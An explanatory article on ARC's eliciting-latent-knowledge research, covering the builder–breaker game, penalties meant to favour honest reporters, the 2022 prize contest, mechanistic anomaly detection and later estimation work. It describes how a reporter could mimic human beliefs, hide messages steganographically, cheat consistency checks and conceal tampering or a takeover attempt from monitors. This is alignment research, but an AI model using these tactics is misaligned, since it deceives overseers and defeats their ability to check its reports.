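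Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that concepts tend to converge in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, neural networks appear to represent many concepts that people recognise, and separately trained networks often develop similar internal representations. This makes it less likely that a predictor would lose every familiar concept, but the breaker only needs a case in which it loses the concept the question is about.

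The theorem also does not show how to find the translation. A correct translation existed in the baseline round too, but training could still have produced the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought people might recognise the right translation if they saw it. They compared this to aliens handing over the code that runs a simulation of our universe, along with a program that turns it into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules, but only a few years to match the code to familiar objects by watching it run. To turn this into a training strategy, the builder would have to explain how people could tell that a match was correct for any Bayes net the breaker proposed, which ARC did not yet know how to do.

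## Can a penalty on the reporter's workings secure honest answers?

Each time the builder improved the training data, the breaker described a bad reporter that did at least as well in training as the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues think that, to prefer the direct translator, the builder has to use something besides the reporters' answers, such as the reporters' size or how much computation they do. They expect many reporters to fit the training data and some of those to answer badly elsewhere. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem for training strategies that are indifferent between equally capable agents. The builder hopes a penalty on the reporter's workings will remove that indifference.

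The builder adds the penalty to the loss:

total loss = question-answering loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts, and ARC's sample code uses 0.1. Suppose the direct translator and the human simulator both answer every training question correctly, and their penalties are 0.2 and 0.3. Their totals are 0.02 and 0.03, so training favours the direct translator. A reporter that always answers "yes" would have a penalty close to 0, but if half its answers are wrong, its total is 0.5. λ can't be too large, because if it were 10, the totals would be 2, 3 and 0.5, and training would favour the reporter that always answers "yes".

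The builder's difficulty is to find a penalty that is reliably smaller for the direct translator. ARC tried five.

### Complexity

The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, including how each concept relates to the others. The direct translator needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor's computation, so it ought to be smaller. The builder can penalise size using the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Stopping training early might have a similar effect.

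The builder can help the direct translator further by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for a single question. If the only question is where the diamonds are, a direct translator needs to find only a few concepts, while a human simulator still needs most of its model of human thinking to answer well. Once the builder has one trustworthy answer, they could train a general reporter that has to agree with it.

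The breaker replies that the human simulator's size depends only on the human Bayes net, while the direct translator's size also depends on the predictor's. Suppose someone asks how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid bodies, it may be easy to find the people. If it represents the room as molecules, atoms or fields, finding the people takes a more and more complicated function. The human simulator stays the same size, so at some point it becomes the smaller of the two.

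ARC's Game of Life world shows how this happens. Five of the objects that people recognise there correspond to definite patterns of cells:

| Object | Live cells | What people know about it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Stays still |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 |
| E | 13 | Moves in a straight line along the grid at speed 2 |

The direct translator must store the pattern behind each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores rules for how the objects behave. For example, a D moves diagonally, and a randomly changing region emits a D on 2 per cent of steps. If a D had 5,000 cells instead of five, people would have to increase the size given in the rule but could keep the rest. ARC therefore expects the rules to grow more slowly than the patterns.

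To see where the preference changes, suppose each stored cell adds one unit to the penalty and the human simulator's rules add a flat 2,000 units. The five patterns have 33 cells in total, counting C at its largest.

| Size of the patterns | Direct translator | Human simulator | Which the penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 33 | 2,000 | Direct translator |
| 50 times larger | 1,650 | 2,000 | Direct translator |
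| 100 times larger | 3,300 | 2,000 | Human simulator |

The preference flips at 2,000 cells, when the patterns are about 61 times larger. If the rules also grew, but slowly, it would flip later. For example, it would flip at 2,500 cells if the rules took 2,000 units plus ten times the square root of the number of cells. Asking only about D would help the direct translator more, because it would have to store only that pattern. The pattern would have to be 400 times larger to take 2,000 units, but a large enough pattern would still flip the preference.

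Beyond the flip, the penalty does harm. Without it, training might have produced either reporter, but with it training favours the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues admit that their example of a predictor that models the world in ever finer physical detail is not very realistic. The refinement also can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. But the breaker needs just one plausible case where translation is more complicated than imitation, and the inner workings of neural networks already looked complicated enough in 2021 for such a case to be possible.

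*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) relies on a related idea about simple explanations. Its model has to explain why various authors wrote a claim, and must consider the possibility that they wrote it because it is true. One fact can explain what many authors wrote, which should favour learning the fact over learning to imitate each author. This depends on explicit assumptions about how such explanations work. A breaker would probably attack those assumptions with a common false belief, which can also explain what many authors wrote.

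### Computation time

The human simulator has to run inference on the human Bayes net to answer even one question, while the direct translator may only need to look up something the predictor has already computed. The builder can therefore penalise the time a reporter takes or limit its computation.

A very large predictor causes trouble here too. If its Bayes net has ten trillion nodes, answering a question may mean examining a great many of them, which takes a lot of computation even if each node takes very little. In the Game of Life, the direct translator has to check every cell of a pattern, so its running time grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The human simulator works with coarse counts, which ARC assumes become coarser as the objects grow. The penalty then switches to favoring the human simulator, just as the penalty on size did.

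But the builder has an answer that wasn't available against the previous counterexample. The human simulator that survived the better training data reasons as well as it can, so the amount of work it does isn't fixed, and a hard problem may take it a very long time. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning rather than start again, and this may avoid more work when the predictor does more reasoning.

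To block this, the breaker has to suppose that the problems in training are fairly easy. If the human simulator could reason perfectly about all of them with a fixed amount of computation, a large enough predictor would again make direct translation require more computation than simulation. Codebreaking problems are too hard for the simulator to do this, but as in the operator's round, they might defeat the direct translator as well.

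The builder therefore again needs the dataset that ARC lacked in that round, one that is too hard only for the bad reporter. Direct translation would also have to save time more efficiently than any other change to the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a dataset, so they found this counterexample much more hopeful for the builder than the earlier ones.

They would also settle for less than complete honesty. If the fastest reporter used direct translation for some of its work, it would have to contain a direct translator, even if the reporter sometimes gave other answers. The builder might then be able to extract the translator.

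### Dependence on late variables

The predictor works out what happens in the vault before it works out what the camera shows, so the forecast video is its last, or most "downstream", result. The human simulator needs this video to predict what a person watching it would believe, whereas the direct translator can use earlier results about the diamond itself. The builder can therefore penalise a reporter for relying on late results.

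Suppose the predictor works through events in order, doing one unit of work for each minute it forecasts. A thief steals the diamond at minute 30 and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera. The screen rips at minute 90, and the video ends at minute 100. After 30 units of the predictor's work, the direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone. The human simulator needs all 100 units, because the video could reveal the theft at any point before it ends.

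The builder also has to count the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, repeat all of the predictor's work itself, and avoid any penalty for using late results.

In the breaker's test case, a thief tampers with the camera at, say, minute 10 so that it will always show the diamond in place, then steals the diamond at minute 30. The thief is very competent and will go ahead only if nobody can detect the theft. The direct translator cannot determine whether the diamond is gone until minute 30, but it is already clear by minute 10 that people will believe the diamond is still there.

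A bad reporter can take advantage of this by stopping as soon as it finds a good argument either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. In this case it stops at minute 10 and answers that the diamond is safe. Looking for such arguments also takes computation, but it is worthwhile if each further step of the predictor takes enough computation.

The shortcut also has to save time in training, where the labels are correct. It might if a camera sometimes froze on a picture of the diamond and nobody took the diamond. A reporter that stopped checking the diamond when the camera froze would still give the right answer, and sooner than one that kept checking. The same shortcut defeats some proposals in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* that let a reporter choose which parts of the predictor to read and penalise it for reading too many.

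### Working with too many predictors

The direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might determine whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes have the same value. If these nodes meant something else, its answers would be nonsense. The human simulator depends only on where the predictor stores the video, so it would work with many other predictors. The builder can penalise a reporter for working with many predictors, for instance in proportion to the logarithm of their number.

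Nobody can count all those predictors, so ARC suggests an indirect measure, which uses a second search to find the simplest predictor with which the reporter still gives plausible answers. The penalty is the reporter's complexity plus how much more complex the real predictor is than this one. A direct translator may be large, but it contains a lot of information about the predictor it translates, so a much simpler predictor is unlikely to work with it.

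Suppose the real predictor has a complexity of 100 units. The direct translator has a complexity of 40, and the simplest predictor that works with it has a complexity of 75, so its penalty is (100 − 75) + 40 = 65. The human simulator has a complexity of 10, but the simplest predictor that works with it has a complexity of 20, so its penalty is (100 − 20) + 10 = 90. This time the penalty favors the direct translator, even though it is the more complex reporter.

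The breaker's bad reporter memorises the real predictor. Before each answer, it quickly checks whether the predictor is the one it memorised. It gives a nonsensical answer if the predictor is different and otherwise behaves like the human simulator. This reporter works with only one predictor and takes little extra time, but it has to store a description of that predictor. In the example, this adds 100 units to its complexity and brings the total penalty to 110, so the trick fails.

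It succeeds if the predictor is simple to describe. A model of physics may apply the same few laws to a huge number of atoms, so its description can be short even though its Bayes net is enormous. If the description takes 12 units, the bad reporter's penalty is 10 + 12 = 22. The direct translator's penalty is still at least 40, because the translator has to find people and diamonds among all those atoms.

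However, a good predictor has to describe both the laws and how things are arranged at the start, including people and their psychology, and this starting arrangement is bound to be complicated. Christiano and colleagues don't think this saves the builder, because both reporters contain a full account of how people answer questions and so would be equally useful for describing the people in the predictor's world. But the researchers don't consider the matter completely settled.

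### Inconsistency across inputs

Each of the human simulator's answers is meant to be convincing about one situation, so the builder can compare its answers across several. Suppose two plans lead to almost the same actions and videos, but the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only when people could have noticed it is probably a human simulator.

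ARC also gives an example where each answer looks reasonable on its own and only the statistics are suspicious. A thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. Over a set of plans, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the thief and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some plans have an innocent-looking feature X, such as repeatedly reading one place in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera, and gives tampering a probability of 49 per cent when X is present. People can see X but don't know that it matters, so they still put the probability at 1 per cent.

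When X is present, the diamond looks safe in about half of the forecast videos. Someone who sees such a video thinks that either the vault stopped the thief or something tampered with the camera, and finds these about equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports each about 25 per cent of the time. It hardly ever reports both, because either one alone explains the video. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6 per cent of the time.

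The direct translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases and a successful defence in 1 per cent. In ARC's example the two are independent, so it reports both together in about half a per cent of cases. If a reporter gives both answers together far less often than independence predicts, that is a sign that it is working backwards from the video. The builder can check for this without knowing how X corrupts the camera.

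A bad reporter can pass such checks only if its answers are consistent across situations, and it may not know which ones the builder will compare. ARC points to a result in theoretical computer science, in which a weak verifier questions powerful provers who want to convince it that something is true. Two provers who can't communicate can convince the verifier of many more truths than one prover could, because neither knows what the other has been asked, which makes a false story hard to keep consistent. Similarly, honesty might become the easiest way for a reporter to stay consistent.

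The breaker's bad reporter starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for pairs of events that will seem suspiciously related, and changes some answers to push the relationship the other way. It could even overcorrect and look more consistent than the direct translator. To choose the direction, it has to compute whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe when X is present. That might require running the enormous predictor many times, which would take more computation than answering honestly.

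The breaker avoids this by supposing a model of intermediate size, accurate enough to reveal the errors people make. If the human net has size N, the intermediate model might have size 2N and the predictor a trillion times N. Even if the compute for each run were proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate model would take only two millionths as much compute as one run of the predictor.

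Christiano and colleagues give two general reasons to expect that a bad reporter could cheat. First, if only the truth could pass the checks, the checks alone would be enough to establish it, but people usually also need a preference for simple theories to choose between consistent stories. Second, the checks depend mostly on the human model, so the work needed to cheat may not grow with the predictor. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would make direct translation much less work than cheating.

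### How strong are the counterexamples?

None of the penalties is a solution under the rules of the game, but the breaker's case is much stronger against some than others. It is strongest against the complexity penalty, because the Game of Life example shows exactly what makes the human simulator smaller. The shortcut against the penalty on late variables is nearly as definite, though it has to save time in training as well as in the case where it goes wrong. Memorising the predictor defeats the penalty it targets only if the predictor is simple to describe. ARC thinks predictors are usually much more complex than their reporters, and it considers that penalty very promising in such cases.

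The arguments against penalising computation time and inconsistency are even weaker. The first assumes that there is no dataset on which answering honestly takes less computation than answering dishonestly, and the second assumes that there is no consistency check that would take too much computation to cheat. Nobody has shown that either is impossible, so a builder who found one could reopen the round.

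ARC's researchers first thought the hardest part of the problem was finding any loss that favoured the direct translator over the human simulator. After they had worked through the penalties, several seemed able to do this in the simplest cases. The researchers were no longer sure whether there was one fundamental difficulty or just a series of technical ones. If there was a fundamental one, they didn't think anyone had found a counterexample that captured it cleanly. Christiano put the chance that the problem can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent.

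### Combining the penalties

A penalty that fails by itself may still force a bad reporter to do some of the work an honest one would do. For example, the reporter that exploits the penalty on late variables looks for arguments about where the diamond is as well as arguments about what people will believe. If the builder knew that the reporter looked for arguments about belief, they could search for a direct translator that scored well when combined with that behavior, then remove the behavior before asking important questions.

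The builder generally won't know what shortcuts a reporter will use. ARC suggests finding them with imitative generalization, which searches for information that people can use themselves. People, with help from AI, would try to get the best score under the penalty, and the search would supply whatever helped them most, including a direct translator and any shortcuts. People could then use the same information to answer honestly. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50 per cent likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to contain a direct translator.

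They also say that, given a powerful AI and unrealistically little time to prepare, they would train many reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails later is most likely to be saying what people would believe, so one alarm should count for more than several reassurances. If each of ten reporters had an independent one-in-five chance of being a direct translator, the chance that at least one was would be about 89 per cent.

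Real reporters wouldn't fail independently, because a predictor that defeats the complexity penalty once will probably defeat it every time. ARC would therefore vary the penalties, network designs and training algorithms. Some reporters would have penalties for late variables. Others would combine penalties for complexity, computation time and working with too many predictors, with different weights on speed. ARC would also add the strongest consistency checks it could find and problems that were as hard as possible for a bad reporter. It had no good method for producing either and would rely on highly skilled people to invent them.

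The training data would vary too, with some reporters learning from a small set of extremely careful labels and others from riskier labels on harder cases. ARC would also withhold some of the data from the predictor, so that the predictor could not reliably infer how much the people checking the answers were able to notice.

Using many reporters makes experimenting safer, because a change that happens to favour the human simulator spoils only some of them. But the argument for trusting a single alarm fails if the builder rewards reporters for saying alarming things or for disagreeing with each other. ARC also thought the whole approach would almost certainly break down once models were large enough to contain learned optimizers, which are processes inside the model that search for good plans or train smaller models.

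### From penalties to reasons

The idea that most excited ARC in 2021 was to look at why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond in the room at minute 10 to still be there at minute 11. The direct translator's answers may fit this expectation because the predictor has one neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between them. The human simulator's answers fit it because it searches for stories that people would find consistent. The builder could prefer reporters whose consistency has a simple explanation, or one that depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues said they couldn't yet define what counts as a "reason" for consistency.

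A year later, in December 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* developed this idea with a new example. Scientists have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires on 0.1 per cent of time steps. If they were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on about 0.0001 per cent of steps, but the scientists observe this on 0.01 per cent, a hundred times as often. The cause is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. The scientists don't know this, but they have a model that predicts the sensors well, and they want to find the part of the model that corresponds to gliders.

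The scientists look for an argument, based on how the model works, that explains why the two sensors fire together so often. Suppose gliders account for 99.99 per cent of the effect and another pattern, the acorn, for the remaining 0.01 per cent. The scientists want to detect gliders but not acorns. ARC had first hoped to do this by choosing the simplest argument that explained most of the effect, which would probably leave out the acorns. ARC thought this approach worked better than its other penalties on reporters, but not always, so it was no longer concentrating on the approach.

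ARC's new method looked for any argument that explains nearly all of the effect in training but doesn't apply to the new case. If the scientists require an argument to explain 99.9 per cent of the effect, they can leave acorns out and still meet that threshold, so the method flags an acorn as possibly not a glider. This requires no preference for simple arguments. But the method may also flag a real glider that came from an unusual source, such as a "glider gun", a pattern that keeps producing gliders. ARC was looking for a way to avoid this, because a method that flags anything unusual would not tell the vault's owner whether the diamond is there.

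## What did the game produce once others joined in?

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had played both sides themselves, so they could easily have missed a strategy that someone else would think of. In early 2022 they offered prizes to anyone who would play the builder. Under the terms in *Prizes for ELK proposals* ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge), an entry earned $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the breaker would need to add something new to the test case. It didn't have to solve the problem. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

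ARC turned its earlier rounds into a list of features that a single test case could combine. One was tampering that replaced the cameras and actuators with a convincing simulation, so that no later action would reveal it. Entrants could show that their strategy worked despite all these features, or argue that some were impossible or contradicted each other. If ARC posted a counterexample to one entry during the contest, later entries had to handle it too.

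The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000 prize. ARC's researchers were surprised by how many good entries they received, but most entries explored approaches they had already considered. This is only weak evidence that few other ideas exist, because the entrants all worked from the same report and the same list of counterexamples.

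### The winning proposals

ARC named the winners behind 29 entries, in six categories. Sixteen of these entries trained the reporter to be useful to another AI. The human simulator gives the same answers whether the diamond is safe or a thief has left a perfect false picture, so its answers reveal less about the predictor's state than an honest reporter's would. The entrants therefore had a second AI use the answers for some task, such as guessing the numbers inside the predictor, and rewarded the reporter if the answers helped. Rewarding varied answers alone wouldn't work, because a reporter could choose at random among the stories that fit the video.

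ARC's counterexample was steganography, which means hiding a message in something that looks ordinary. If a reporter can phrase each answer in eight equally good ways, its choice of phrasing can carry three bits of information, and 100 answers can carry 300. Entrants tried to prevent this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. ARC replied that the reporter could still hide a message in facts that neither the video nor the other answers settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A suspected break-in also leaves many such details open, so avoiding questions about the moon wouldn't be enough. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could always hide a message this way with a feasible amount of computation. Because the counterexample needed this substantial extra assumption, ARC gave these entries prizes.

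Sam Marks proposed penalising a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little. For example, a robber might put a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and halving the time on each later attempt. By the tenth, this takes about two thousandths of a second, and the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding "not" changes a sentence only slightly but can greatly change the world it describes, so the direct translator's answers would also change a lot.

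Six entries limited how much of the predictor a reporter could read. Some entrants fixed in advance which parts the reporter could read, to block the shortcut available when it chooses them itself. But a predictor might store a fact in different places depending on the order in which it detected things, so information about the diamond might have no fixed location. Others gave each reporter a random selection of parts and hoped that some selections would allow translation but not simulation. This fails if simulation needs so few parts that almost any selection large enough for translation also allows simulation.

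Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant known only as "P", wanted to compress the predictor's state enough that it no longer showed what people would see but could still answer questions. A bad compressor could work out what people would believe and store only that, which would take very little space. ARC was unsure whether this was computationally feasible, since the most obvious method lists every possible world.

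Three entries involved training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. For a weak predictor, the direct translator may be the simplest reporter. If adapting it to the next predictor adds 5 units of complexity and switching to a human simulator adds 50, training should keep the direct translator. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that acquires a second way of making predictions, as when someone who has been tracking individual cells in the Game of Life starts tracking gliders too. If translating the new method adds 200 units, it is simpler to add a human simulator for that method alone. Whether the reporter answers honestly then depends on how the predictor represents a fact. ARC noted that the entries resemble a hope held by many machine-learning researchers, that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest if only small updates are needed to keep it so.

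The breaker won all these rounds, but some of the wins required new assumptions that ARC itself found doubtful.

### Demski's proposal

Abram Demski, who had also written about the game as a philosophical method, was the only winner in his category. He proposed testing the reporter on what would follow if one of its answers were different:

1. A person questions the reporter about a situation, then chooses a different answer to one of the questions, such as "the diamond is gone".
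2. The training procedure looks for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer.
3. It recomputes everything in the predictor that depends on the part it changed.
4. The reporter answers other questions about the new state, and the person judges whether those answers are plausible.

The direct translator gets the diamond's position from the predictor, so the smallest change should remove the diamond from the predictor's version of the room. The recomputed state should then include the consequences of a theft. The person can also ask for a theft that leaves the video unchanged. An ordinary human simulator can't pass this test, because it gives the same answers whenever the video is the same.

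In the earlier round, a human operator had to carry out the tampering, so training covered only tricks that a person could think of. In Demski's version, the person only has to name the result, however complicated the events that would produce it.

ARC gave two counterexamples. In the first, the reporter isn't "local", meaning its answer to a question doesn't depend on a fixed set of variables in the predictor. It is then unclear which variables the procedure should change.

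In the second, the reporter always checks one part of the predictor's state, which ARC calls the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter behaves like the human simulator. If something has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "assume the diamond is gone", and predicts how a person who assumed this would answer. Suppose removing the diamond properly requires changing 5,000 numbers in the predictor, while writing the message requires changing 20. The procedure searches for the smallest change, so it writes the message. The reporter's later answers all fit the assumption, and the person finds nothing wrong with them.

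Later attempts to repair the proposal focused on this message. Demski suggested penalising a reporter for always looking in the same place, but a message could be spread throughout the predictor. Adding random noise to the predictor's state might erase the message, unless the reporter used many copies of it. The builder could then penalise changing many numbers, to discourage copying. But 100 copies of a 20-number message take only 2,000 numbers, fewer than the 5,000 for an honest change. If the honest change took only 50 numbers, the penalty would work. The second counterexample therefore depends on the first, because an honest change is large when the information about the diamond is spread widely.

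Another repair uses one reporter to make the change and a second to answer the questions, in the hope that the second can't read the first one's code. The breaker can suppose that both reporters learn the same code, or that one can work out the other's. A third repair compresses the altered state before the second reporter sees it, which should remove a message unrelated to the vault. But the message could survive if hidden in changes that also affect the predicted video. None of these repairs rules out cheating, though they make it harder, which might be useful in practice.

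### A disputed counterexample

In the comments under the Alignment Research Center's results, one prizewinner argued that ARC had no counterexample to another of their proposals. They wanted to train a model to generate the predictor's internal state, z, from a question Q and its answer A. To answer a question about a new state, the builder would then choose the answer with the highest value of

P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A)

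The first term is how likely the answer is before anyone looks at the predictor, and the second is how likely the model is to generate this state from that answer. If "safe" has a prior probability of 0.9 and a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the state, it scores 0.9 billionths. If "stolen" has a prior of 0.1 and a one-in-a-million chance, it scores 100 billionths, so the builder chooses "stolen". The entrant thought it would be simplest for the model to turn the word "diamond" into a representation of a diamond. Working out every scene that people might mistake for a diamond would take extra computation, which training would penalise.

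Christiano asked for more detail several times, since the answer depended on the kind of model. For the most promising kind, he sketched a new counterexample in which the model fills in the state piece by piece. At first it treats the human answer as correct and predicts no hidden tampering. If a piece shows tampering anyway, the model treats the answer as probably wrong and stops relying on it. It could then generate a state in which the diamond has been stolen, even though the human answer was "safe". Christiano said this wasn't yet a formal description. The entrant objected that such an exception wouldn't improve the model's performance in training, where the answers are always right, but later withdrew the comment.

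The players spent much of this exchange establishing what the strategy was. ARC's rule that either player can ask for more precision helped by narrowing a disagreement about a whole approach to a question about what one kind of model would learn. But this took many messages, and the breaker's final reply was still only a sketch.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In November 2022, a month before the glider example, Christiano described the general approach behind it in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, based on joint work with Mark Xu. In the vault, researchers would look for the reason the predictor forecasts a visible diamond when nobody has tampered with the cameras. They would then flag as an anomaly any plan where it forecasts a diamond for a different reason, such as a false picture.

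This method avoids two of the earlier counterexamples. It doesn't train a reporter to match human answers, so training can't produce a human simulator instead of the direct translator. It also doesn't need to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, so ontology mismatch is less of an obstacle. But researchers have to define "reason", and they need training cases free of tampering.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to define reasons using heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by treating events as independent until someone points out a connection between them. In ARC's example, gliders are the connection between the two sensors. The argument doesn't have to prove that the new estimate is right, and a later argument can revise it. ARC described formalising this kind of reasoning as central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge. In an interview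 with Filan (2023), Xu discussed how a formal definition might also help detect an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to do harm.

Researchers at EleutherAI, a research group that studies language models, tried several practical versions. They reported in their *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* that their new methods didn't consistently outperform simpler ones that used only a model's activations, the numbers it computes while running. The new methods didn't use heuristic arguments, so the result is only weak evidence about whether ARC's version would work.

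Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. By 2026 it was an optional part of ARC's plan and "mostly on the back burner".

### Doing better than random samples

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) took up a more concrete goal, which it explained in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose a detector labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, and researchers want to know how often the model would cause a catastrophe. They could test random inputs, but they would need an enormous number if catastrophes were very rare.

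Knowing how the model and detector work could save most of this effort. In ARC's example, an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Researchers can estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸. Without knowing about the three conditions, they would need about 10¹⁸ samples.

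ARC conjectures that an estimate based on a model's structure can always be at least as good as one from random samples. It calls this the matching sampling principle. For every kind of network there should be an estimator that takes the network's parameters, an explanation of their structure, a question c and a tolerance ε. The explanation can be no longer than roughly the size of the network, and the estimator can take only about as long as running the network 1/ε² times. Its error must satisfy

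average of (estimate − true value)² ≤ ε² × average variance of the network's output

where both averages are over random choices of c. With ε = 0.1, the estimator has about as much time as it takes to test 100 random inputs, and it must be as accurate as the average of those 100 results.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which ARC can't yet define formally. Roughly, it may not assume that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and the only available explanation suggests that its average output is 0. If the estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, it should raise its estimate only to about 0.0001, whereas random sampling would give an estimate of 1. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects that a short explanation for this exists, and the estimator needs that explanation to give the right answer.

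ARC's first version of the principle left out c, so the explanation could state the average output and the estimator could copy it without using anything about the network's structure. ARC fixed this by asking about many possible values of c. Its researchers were still using the breaker's method of looking for a way to meet a requirement without doing what it was meant to ensure, but now on a mathematical statement.

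The newer work also responds to two counterexamples from the original game. One was that explaining what a predictor has learned might take people and their assistants far more computation than training it. ARC now wants an algorithm to build the explanation during training, in time proportional to the training time. No person has to understand it. This helps only if explanations are about as easy to find as the behaviour they explain. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives less than even odds that they are.

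The other counterexample came up in the contest. Some entrants wanted to detect a human simulator by testing whether they could easily adapt it to predict other human behaviour. ARC replied that the simulator might be obfuscated, or scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could adapt it. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that an observer with realistic computing power learns nothing from its code beyond which outputs it gives for which inputs. Inspecting a finished network might then be hopeless. Winer's answer is to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

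### Was ARC still playing the game?

By 2026 most of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work consisted of mathematics and measurement. It had an algorithm that, averaged over random parameter settings, estimates the average output of a common type of simple network more efficiently than random sampling does. ARC and AIcrowd launched a new contest to improve such algorithms. Entrants have to produce better estimates, whereas in the 2022 contest they had to propose a strategy that ARC couldn't break with its existing counterexamples.

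ARC had also started testing related methods on small language models. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described experiments on networks with one to four layers to estimate the chance of outputs too rare to appear in random samples, such as the abnormal outputs of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Trained networks remain much harder to explain than random ones. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of very small networks, would be a huge milestone.

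Even with a successful estimator, the owner might not know whether the diamond is in the vault. Christiano suggests estimating the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. This should reveal an AI's attempt to take control if an investigation would uncover it, but he acknowledges that it wouldn't reveal an attempt hidden so well that investigators would find nothing. To detect such an attempt, researchers would have to ask about the causes of what people observe as well as the observations themselves, and he says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently. The original problem is still part of ARC's plan, but ARC has postponed it until it can explain networks at all.

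### How the forecasts fared

Five years after Christiano described his method, ARC had not found a strategy that lacked a plausible story of failure, or a clear explanation of why no such strategy could exist.

| Forecast | Who and when | Probability | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers can find an alignment strategy with no plausible story of failure | Christiano, March 2021 | 25–50% | None found |
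| Eliciting latent knowledge is possible in the worst case | Christiano, December 2021 | 50% | Still open |
| Major progress within a year that changes the picture | Christiano, December 2021 | 25% | Probably did not happen |
| A full worst-case solution | Xu, after the contest | About 33% | None found |

The first forecast, from *My research methodology*, covers more than latent knowledge. The next two are Christiano's own, and he and his colleagues note that their views differed on these questions.

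Only the third had a deadline, and Xu was optimistic about it in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's results. After about nine months of work, he thought ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't found anything like a core obstruction, and he still expected significant progress within the year. By December 2022 ARC had changed its approach to mechanistic anomaly detection. That is hard to count as major progress, since nobody at ARC could state the idea as a conjecture years later, though it could be called a qualitative change in the picture. This doesn't show that Christiano was overconfident, because an event with a 25 per cent chance should not happen three times out of four.

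The forecasts without deadlines are harder to judge. Five years without a solution should make one seem less likely, but ARC spent much of that time on anomalies and estimation rather than on searching for a better way to train a reporter. The 2026 impossibility theorem doesn't settle the question either, because it covers only some training strategies.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10 per cent. His earlier figure of 50 per cent was the chance that a solution is possible at all, however long it takes to find, so the two aren't directly comparable. He describes the new programme as a specific bet that could be wrong. If it fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

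## What does a counterexample found on paper establish?

In the rounds ARC published, the breaker always won. Yet in a December 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano said it was fairly plausible that existing best practices would be enough for a good outcome, if a competent team that cared about alignment applied them well. He did not conclude that AI systems would deceive people, or even that better methods were needed. The breaker's wins don't contradict his view, because a counterexample supports a much weaker claim than it may seem to.

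### Can fail, probably fails, always fails

Let W(x, y) mean that training strategy x produces an honest reporter in case y. People can draw three different conclusions from a breaker's win:

| Conclusion | What it means | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy x can fail | W(x, y) is false for some plausible y | One sound counterexample |
| Strategy x is likely to fail | W(x, y) is false in most of the cases people will actually meet | Knowledge of how common the bad cases are |
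| Every strategy fails | For every x, W(x, y) is false for some plausible y | An argument that covers all strategies |

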